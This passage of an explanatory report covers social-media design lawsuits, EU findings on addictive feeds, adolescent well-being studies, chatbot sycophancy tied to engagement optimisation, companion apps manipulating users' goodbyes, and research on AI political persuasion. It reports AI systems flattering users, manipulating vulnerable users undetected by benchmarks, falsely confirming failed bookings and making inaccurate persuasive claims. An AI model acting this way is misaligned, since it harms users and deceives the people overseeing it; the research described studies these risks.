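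Most of the other prominent cases have ended in settlements. Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal stopped a federal trial in its second week. A separate agreement with Texas brought the potential total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

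A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers, began with jury selection on 28 October. Meta settled with one of them days before the trial and with the other on 30 October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled three days later, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports, so the jury never reached a verdict. Outsiders can't infer from the settlements how strong the evidence was, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost too much.

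### The European Commission's findings

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to users' mental wellbeing, and to reduce them effectively. The European Commission enforces these duties and does not have to prove that a feed injured any particular child. It has issued three sets of preliminary findings about the design of feeds.

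| Platform and date | Mechanism alleged | Main changes demanded |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 6 February 2026 | A constant supply of new content feeds the urge to scroll and puts users on "autopilot" | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system |
| Instagram and Facebook, 10 July 2026 | Autoplay, infinite scroll and personalised recommendations encourage compulsive use | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make recommendations less dependent on engagement |
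| TikTok, 6 November 2026 | Interest in a subject brings more videos about it, which can harm users when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image | Stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on stated preferences, improve user controls and test the algorithm regularly |

In February the European Commission also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) adds that users can easily dismiss the app's time-management tools. The Commission made similar criticisms of Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), including that Meta's parental controls work only for parents with enough skill and time.

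The November case deals most directly with ranking. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission argues that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when that is content about mental health struggles. According to Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026), officials said they had analysed around 20,000 videos with psychologists and psychiatrists, and had deliberately chosen ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Their examples included "what I eat in a day" videos, which may be harmless individually but damaging when someone sees hundreds of them. The Commission found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*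 (2026) reports that the Commission also concluded that TikTok gave viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something. A teenager who lingers on videos that upset her could therefore keep getting them after asking for fewer.

TikTok had identified much of this risk itself. Its 2025 risk report acknowledged that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm wellbeing even when every video follows the rules. Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok rated a broad category of engagement risks "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. TikTok supported the lower rating with figures on the removal of rule-breaking videos. But its main safeguard, "dispersion", spaces out similar videos that the rules allow, so those figures don't measure whether dispersion works.

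In some of Amnesty's tests of TikTok, the feed of an account posing as a child's went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). Such tests can show what the software can recommend, but not how many real children get such a feed or what it does to them.

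TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*) and said it gives users direct control over what they see. Meta and the other companies in the American lawsuits deny designing their platforms to addict young people and point to the safety measures they have introduced.

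None of the three findings is final. The companies can examine the Commission's evidence and reply, and a confirmed breach could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) predicts that the cases will have trouble in court, because the DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention autoplay, and the Commission has never issued guidelines on the subject. The Commission took about seventeen months to go from preliminary findings to a decision in its case against X. At that pace, binding decisions on the February and July findings would come in the second half of 2027.

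### What studies of adolescents have found

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms adolescents on average. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. This correlation could also arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

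Studies that follow the same children over time can test that, but their results conflict. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Cheng and colleagues (2025) followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester and found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the next year.

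In an experiment with about 35,000 people, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid some Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations (SD) among Facebook users and 0.04 SD among Instagram users. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement was larger, about 0.11 SD, among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram.

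Reviews of such experiments also differ. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Burnell and colleagues (2025) pooled 32 randomised trials of cutting down on social media and found an improvement in well-being of 0.17 SD. Critics of Ferguson object that he combined experiments lasting a day with ones lasting weeks, although quitting may feel unpleasant at first. Improvements may also be overstated, because participants know they have given up social media and may report feeling better if they expect to. Most participants have been adults or students rather than younger teenagers.

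The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who blames phones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that such experiments miss the main harm. A girl who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online, but if her whole class quit, they might see each other more. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin came closest to testing this in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students at colleges that already had it with those at colleges that did not. Its arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This is good evidence that a social network can harm a community of young people, but Facebook had no ranked news feed for most of that period. The researchers attribute the harm mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably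 with others.

An effect that is small on average can differ widely between individuals. Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch adolescents six times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46 per cent tended to feel better, 10 per cent tended to feel worse and the rest felt no different. Even a small effect that was the same for everyone could matter to public health. If depressive symptoms follow a bell curve and the 10 per cent of teenagers with the most symptoms count as depressed, worsening everyone's symptoms by 0.1 standard deviations would raise that share to about 12 per cent.

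The evidence therefore best supports the view that social media does a small amount of harm on average, and probably more to some young women and vulnerable teenagers. It gives less support to the views that social media is harmless or that it is the main cause of a mental health crisis. The evidence is weakest on the effects of ranking, because nearly all these studies compare using more social media with using less. Stray and colleagues tested healthier rankings and found no change in well-being, but their experiments did not focus on teenagers or on content about depression and dieting.

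The companies can run better tests. In 2020 Meta studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings that became public in 2025. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. TikTok kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according to an internal review that Bloomberg obtained and Martin describes. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone can't show what effect the changes would have had, but comparing the whole control group with other users could. Outside researchers would need TikTok's records to do that.

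## Chatbots that profit from keeping people talking

A recommender system can choose only among existing posts, but a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes a new reply to what each user has just typed. A company that rewards replies people like, or replies that keep them talking, can therefore change the content of the replies as well as the order in which people see things. One likely result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge their answers instead of improving the answers.

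### How engagement pressure gets in

A chatbot runs on a language model, which a company first trains on large amounts of text and then adjusts through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the adjustment works. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company's software scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like those that scored well. The score combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, safe and liked by users.

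The weights given to accuracy, helpfulness and user approval in training matter, as weights do in a feed's ranking formula. For example, a user might ask about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and helpfulness and 0.5 for expected user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a tenth of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. At four-tenths, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

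Engagement can also influence which version of a model a company releases. Before a launch, OpenAI tests each candidate version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their "usage patterns". If more people come back to one version the next day, the company has a reason to release it, whether they came back because it fixed their code or because it praised them.

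Irvine and colleagues (2023) tested a way to keep users talking on Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters. They trained a second model to predict from users' behaviour which replies would keep a conversation going. The chatbot then drafted several replies each time and sent the one that scored highest. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and raised the share of users who returned by more than 30 per cent.

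Companies have a financial reason to do these things. A longer conversation offers more chances to show advertisements. A subscriber pays the same fee however much she writes, and the company pays for the computing power behind each reply, so an extra hour of chat may lose it money. But the company gains if she feels too attached to cancel. That attachment can be strong. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers.

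### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was also the model in the best-documented case of sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing an update to it on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

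The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The BBC reported an exchange, posted by a user, in which the user said they had stopped taking their medication and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

OpenAI's test results before the launch had looked good, but its release process included no test for sycophancy, a risk its staff had discussed for some time. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but trial users liked it, and the company sided with the users. The New York Times reported in November 2025, citing four employees, that trial users were also more likely to return to this version daily.

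By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over problems with personality or honesty, even when user trials look good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers.

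In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the model's flattery, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This should help with flattery that people come to resent, but it would do less for someone who grows dependent on a chatbot and stays satisfied with it for months.

This explanation of the cause comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The company published no experiment that added or removed the ratings signal alone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from it. OpenAI also says the signal is useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

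### Training a model on simulated users

Researchers can run the experiment that OpenAI did not publish, at least on small models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that training on simulated user feedback can teach a model to manipulate the few users who respond to manipulation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and each round of training made it more likely to give the kinds of reply that were rated highly.

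The simulated conversations covered four situations, and in each the researchers set up a way for bad behaviour to earn good ratings:

- Users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported it. The model began to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model falsely told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
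- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model left out the risks.
- Users asked political questions that gave away their opinions. The model came to agree strongly with even extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. But in the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded them, which is unrealistic because most people who confide in a chatbot about drugs would probably not welcome encouragement. The researchers therefore repeated the first situation with a mixture of users. In the most extreme mixture, only 2 per cent rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

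This follows from rewarding the model for good ratings. Of every 100 users, 98 give bad ratings to a model that encourages their drug use, and the other two give bad ratings to one that doesn't. Only a model that tells the two groups apart gets good ratings from everyone. The model did not need an explicit label to do this. The descriptions originally hinted that the exploitable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed those hints.

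Standard tests missed the problem. The model trained with 2 per cent exploitable users scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. These benchmarks rarely contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. A company that checked average behaviour could also miss the problem, because the model treats nearly everyone well.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful replies. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking conversations, it stopped the false confirmations but left the model steering people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

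The users were all simulated, and the researchers decided what the exploitable ones would like. The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users reward them. The same kinds of behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model. All of these models are far smaller than the ones companies now sell.

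Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who received sycophantic replies became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated these replies higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between models by user ratings or return visits would therefore have favoured the one that gave worse advice.

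In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small models to win over simulated audiences. Models trained to write sales pitches sold 6.3 per cent more, but their pitches contained 14 per cent more deceptive claims. On simulated social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation nearly tripled. These increases occurred even though the models had been told to stay truthful. As in the earlier experiment, the audiences were language models, so the size of these effects may not carry over to people.

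### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps offer AI characters as friends, partners or confidants, and earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. A user's goodbye is valuable to these apps because the user is about to leave but is still reading. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how the apps respond to goodbyes.

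The researchers had GPT-4o play a user and exchange four pairs of messages with a companion. They then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Share of goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
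| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Across the first five apps, the share of manipulative replies was 37.4 per cent. The most common tactic, used in about a third of them, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, hinting at something the user would miss by leaving, and role-playing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

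These figures cover only replies to goodbyes, and most conversations don't include a goodbye. In three sets of conversations with real people, De Freitas and colleagues found that 11.5 to 23.2 per cent did. If users of the five apps behave similarly, the apps would reply manipulatively to a goodbye in roughly 4 to 9 per cent of conversations. The rate would be higher for the most engaged users, because people say goodbye more often after long conversations.

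The table doesn't show why the apps differ. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it had no paid extras at the time. This fits the idea that commercial pressure causes the manipulation, but Flourish is only one app. Chai had the lowest rate among the other five, even though it carries advertisements and Irvine and colleagues had shown how to lengthen its conversations. Some clinging replies may come from the romantic fiction that models learn from, or from the way users write their characters, rather than from a company's decision to keep people online, but a company that measures engagement still has little reason to remove them.

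To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built a companion chatbot and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. After a polite farewell, participants sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. They sent 0.93 messages when the companion claimed to exist only for them and begged them to stay, and 1.59 when it described grabbing their arm.

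The "one more thing" reply worked by making people curious. Several other replies got people to write back partly by making them angry. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed, although some of the replies seemed designed to cause guilt. Of 250 participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook had the same effect whether the conversation had lasted 5 minutes or 15. In a third, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the begging, 74 after the restraint and 43 after the curiosity hook. The curiosity hook held people longest and did the least damage to the company's goodwill, so companies have no commercial reason to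 give it up.

An extra minute and a half is a small harm by itself. The researchers paid participants who had never used the companion before, so the experiments can't show how someone who has confided in a character for months would respond. Guilt might work much better on that person. The researchers also didn't measure whether people came back the next day, which matters more to a subscription business than whether they stay a little longer.

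### Loneliness and AI companions

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. In most countries, young people more often rated their AI companionship medium than high or low. About 93 per cent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who use AI for company also have human friends.

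Survey respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The survey covers a single point in time, and the researchers warn that it cannot determine whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. For example, moving to a new town might make a teenager both lonely and more likely to talk to a chatbot.

Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so here too loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. In earlier experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness, largely because people felt heard.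 None of these studies lasted long enough to test whether a companion that relieves loneliness for an evening could deepen it over a year by replacing time with friends.

### Advertising in and from conversations

People tell chatbots things they might not type into a search box, which makes the conversations valuable to advertisers. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not target advertisements using conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or union membership. People could opt out only by not using the assistant. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

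In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It matches them to the subject of the conversation and, if the user allows it, to past chats. OpenAI said that advertisements do not influence the answers, that advertisers never see conversations and get only totals such as views and clicks, and that no advertisements appear near discussions of health or politics. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

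These promises address privacy and bias in favour of sponsors, but they leave the incentive to keep people talking, because people who talk more still see more advertisements. The promise about time spent would limit that incentive most, but outsiders cannot check it. In its 2025 account, OpenAI listed usage patterns among the things it measures when testing a new model, and a company can favour the version people return to without setting a target for time spent.

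### The state lawsuits

American states have begun to investigate these incentives. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, demanded documents from OpenAI about its advertising, how it keeps users engaged and ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating.

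On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

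The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent. The April 2025 update supports part of this claim, because OpenAI has admitted that it released a sycophantic model after users responded well. But the company withdrew the model within days and says it never intended the behaviour. To prove a deliberate strategy, the states would need internal documents like those that hurt Meta in Los Angeles. Section 230, which kept content out of the Los Angeles case, may be less of an obstacle for the states because it covers what users post, and ChatGPT's replies are written by OpenAI's own software.

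OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). These include parental controls, reminders to take a break and a version for teenagers introduced in August. The company wants industry-wide rules. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

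The average is reasonable evidence against the idea that ChatGPT holds most teenagers' attention the way a video feed does, but it can hide heavy use among the teenagers the states are most worried about. If 95 teenagers in 100 spent 8 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other five spent two hours, the average would be 13.6 minutes.

Florida sued OpenAI in June. California followed in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

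## What makes an AI persuasive

A political campaign or government that wants to change people's minds needs a chatbot that argues for a fixed position, rather than a sycophantic one that agrees with what its user already thinks. Four things could make such a chatbot more persuasive: a larger model, training by its developer to persuade, better instructions on how to argue from whoever deploys it, and personalisation, which means adapting a message to facts known or inferred about its recipient. Personalisation added the least in the largest study so far, although much of the public alarm has concerned the use of personal data.

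Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated the statements again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations shifted agreement by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

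| Source of persuasive power | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Developer's general training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | Choosing the reply that a second model rates most persuasive | 2.32 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | The same method | 0.63 |
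| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Personal data | With the listener's data against without | 0.43 |

Anyone can rewrite a model's instructions in a minute to make it more persuasive, but few organisations can afford to train a model with ten times the computing power.

### Larger and newer models

The largest model in the study took more than 10,000 times as much computing power to train as the smallest, and each tenfold increase raised persuasion by 1.59 points. The clearest evidence comes from open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. Among these, the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among commercial models, which companies train in different and secret ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or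 xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), although outsiders estimate that both took at least five times as much computing power to train.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an earlier comparison of 24 models, tested only single written messages. Its researchers suspected that large models might have abilities that a 200-word text could not show. The later results give this some support. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points.

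*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. It used two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, and counted how many people took the chatbot's side afterwards. In August 2025, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier trial of an older model, Claude 3.5, had found no significant difference between a chatbot and campaign advertising. But the video lasted no more than a minute, while the typical chatbot wrote about 600 words, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

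In November 2025 Chen and colleagues tested newer models, which always argued against the participant's existing view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The researchers conclude that gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their two trials don't clearly show an increase from one generation to the next. Claude Sonnet 4 had already averaged about 19 points in August, though the change of design makes the comparison rough.

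### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to persuade. In the first, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This had no significant effect on persuasion. In the second, they trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn, it chose the reply it rated highest from at least 12 drafts. The same technique had lengthened conversations on the Chai app.

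Choosing replies in this way raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a competitive persuader without relying on a large company or being constrained by its safeguards. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their draft replies are too similar for the second model's choice to make much difference.

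The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o was larger than the gain from either method. OpenAI had changed the model's training between August and March, but outsiders can't tell how it changed or whether the company meant to make the model more persuasive.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit from imitation. They trained a version of the same small Llama model in three stages and had 835 Americans read the resulting texts on ten issues. The first stage used conspiracy websites, to stop the model refusing requests for persuasion. The second trained it on persuasive arguments, which increased attitude change by 0.30 SD over the first stage alone. The third trained it on pairs of arguments to favour the more persuasive one, and added a negligible 0.03 SD.

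Imitation may have worked here because the model had more room to improve. Dalmiere's team started with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy pages, while Hackenburg's started with models that could already hold a good conversation. The final stage also reused data from the stage before, so the model may have had little left to learn from it.

### Instructions and factual claims

The British experiments tested eight versions of the chatbot's instructions, assigned at random. The simplest, which was only to be as persuasive as possible, shifted people's views by 8.3 points. Telling the chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simplest instruction: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before making a case.

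To find out why facts helped, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight versions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models.

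Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a model can produce relevant information almost instantly, which even an expert human debater can't do. Someone who hears 25 claims in nine minutes will probably find a few of them new, and has no time to check the others. However, the experiments didn't test how listeners reacted to individual claims. The AI researcher Jillian Fisher says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that it is still an open question why facts make chatbots more persuasive but don't do the same for human persuaders.

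*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also found that models persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. Part of its evidence is that the models became less persuasive when the researchers forbade them to use facts. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general.

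Their own trials, which reused the British study's factual instructions and found no overall benefit, give a stronger reason for doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 17.4 per cent of people with plain instructions and 20.3 per cent with the factual ones, but GPT-5 moved 20.4 per cent with plain instructions and only 11.0 per cent with the factual ones. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not produce larger shifts. Larger shifts were most strongly associated with calls to action, such as urging someone to sign a petition, which GPT-5 made often under plain instructions. These calls may not have caused the shifts, since a chatbot may suggest a petition because the listener is already starting to agree. Dense factual argument clearly helped the models in the British study, but it does not reliably help every model.

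### The cost in accuracy

Most of what the chatbots told people was true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81 per cent of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

Accuracy fell, though, under most of the changes that increased persuasion:

- Instructions to use facts cut the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent for the March version of GPT-4o, and from 70 to 56 per cent for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments.
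- The March version of GPT-4o made 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims than the August version.
- Choosing the most persuasive reply cost the open models 2.2 percentage points of accuracy.

The researchers also picked out the combinations of model, training, instructions and personal data that they expected to persuade best. These combinations moved people by 15.9 points. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

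The models' false claims do not seem to make them more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, false claims had no extra effect once the total number of claims was taken into account. More likely, a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts adding false ones. If so, a developer could in principle remove the errors and keep the persuasiveness. Training by imitation made the open models 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

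Errors may also favour one side. Lin and colleagues studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. According to a commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025), this can happen even when the models are instructed to stay truthful.

### Personal data and Cambridge Analytica

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots personal data in three ways. In the simplest, they added the participant's initial rating and own explanation of it to the chatbot's instructions. In the second, they trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine other items, including age, gender, education, party and trust in AI. In the third, they gave all the data to the model that chose between draft replies. Personal data increased the chatbots' persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points (95 per cent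 confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

Microtargeting, the practice of sending different messages to small groups or individuals selected using data about them, has a very different reputation. That reputation comes in large part from Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. It claimed to hold more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, according to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at using voters' psychological vulnerabilities to sway them. Some of its data came from an app that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had used to collect information from Facebook.

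Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the company's servers and reported its final conclusions to Parliament. ICO (2020) cited an estimate that the company had bought over 130 billion data points, which would be about 565 each for 230 million people. The company built its models mostly with "off the shelf" tools, and its staff worried about its leaders' public claims about its influence. The regulator found no involvement by the company in Britain's EU referendum beyond some initial enquiries. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and Nix is barred from running a company for seven years. The investigation concerned the handling of data and did not measure whether the advertisements had changed any votes.

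Later experiments tested the idea behind the company's claims. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked people in Britain to rate political advertisements and measured the participants' openness to experience, a personality trait. Participants found advertisements that suited their personality slightly more persuasive. When ChatGPT rewrote the advertisements to suit more or less open readers, the effect was less than half as large. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of tailoring.

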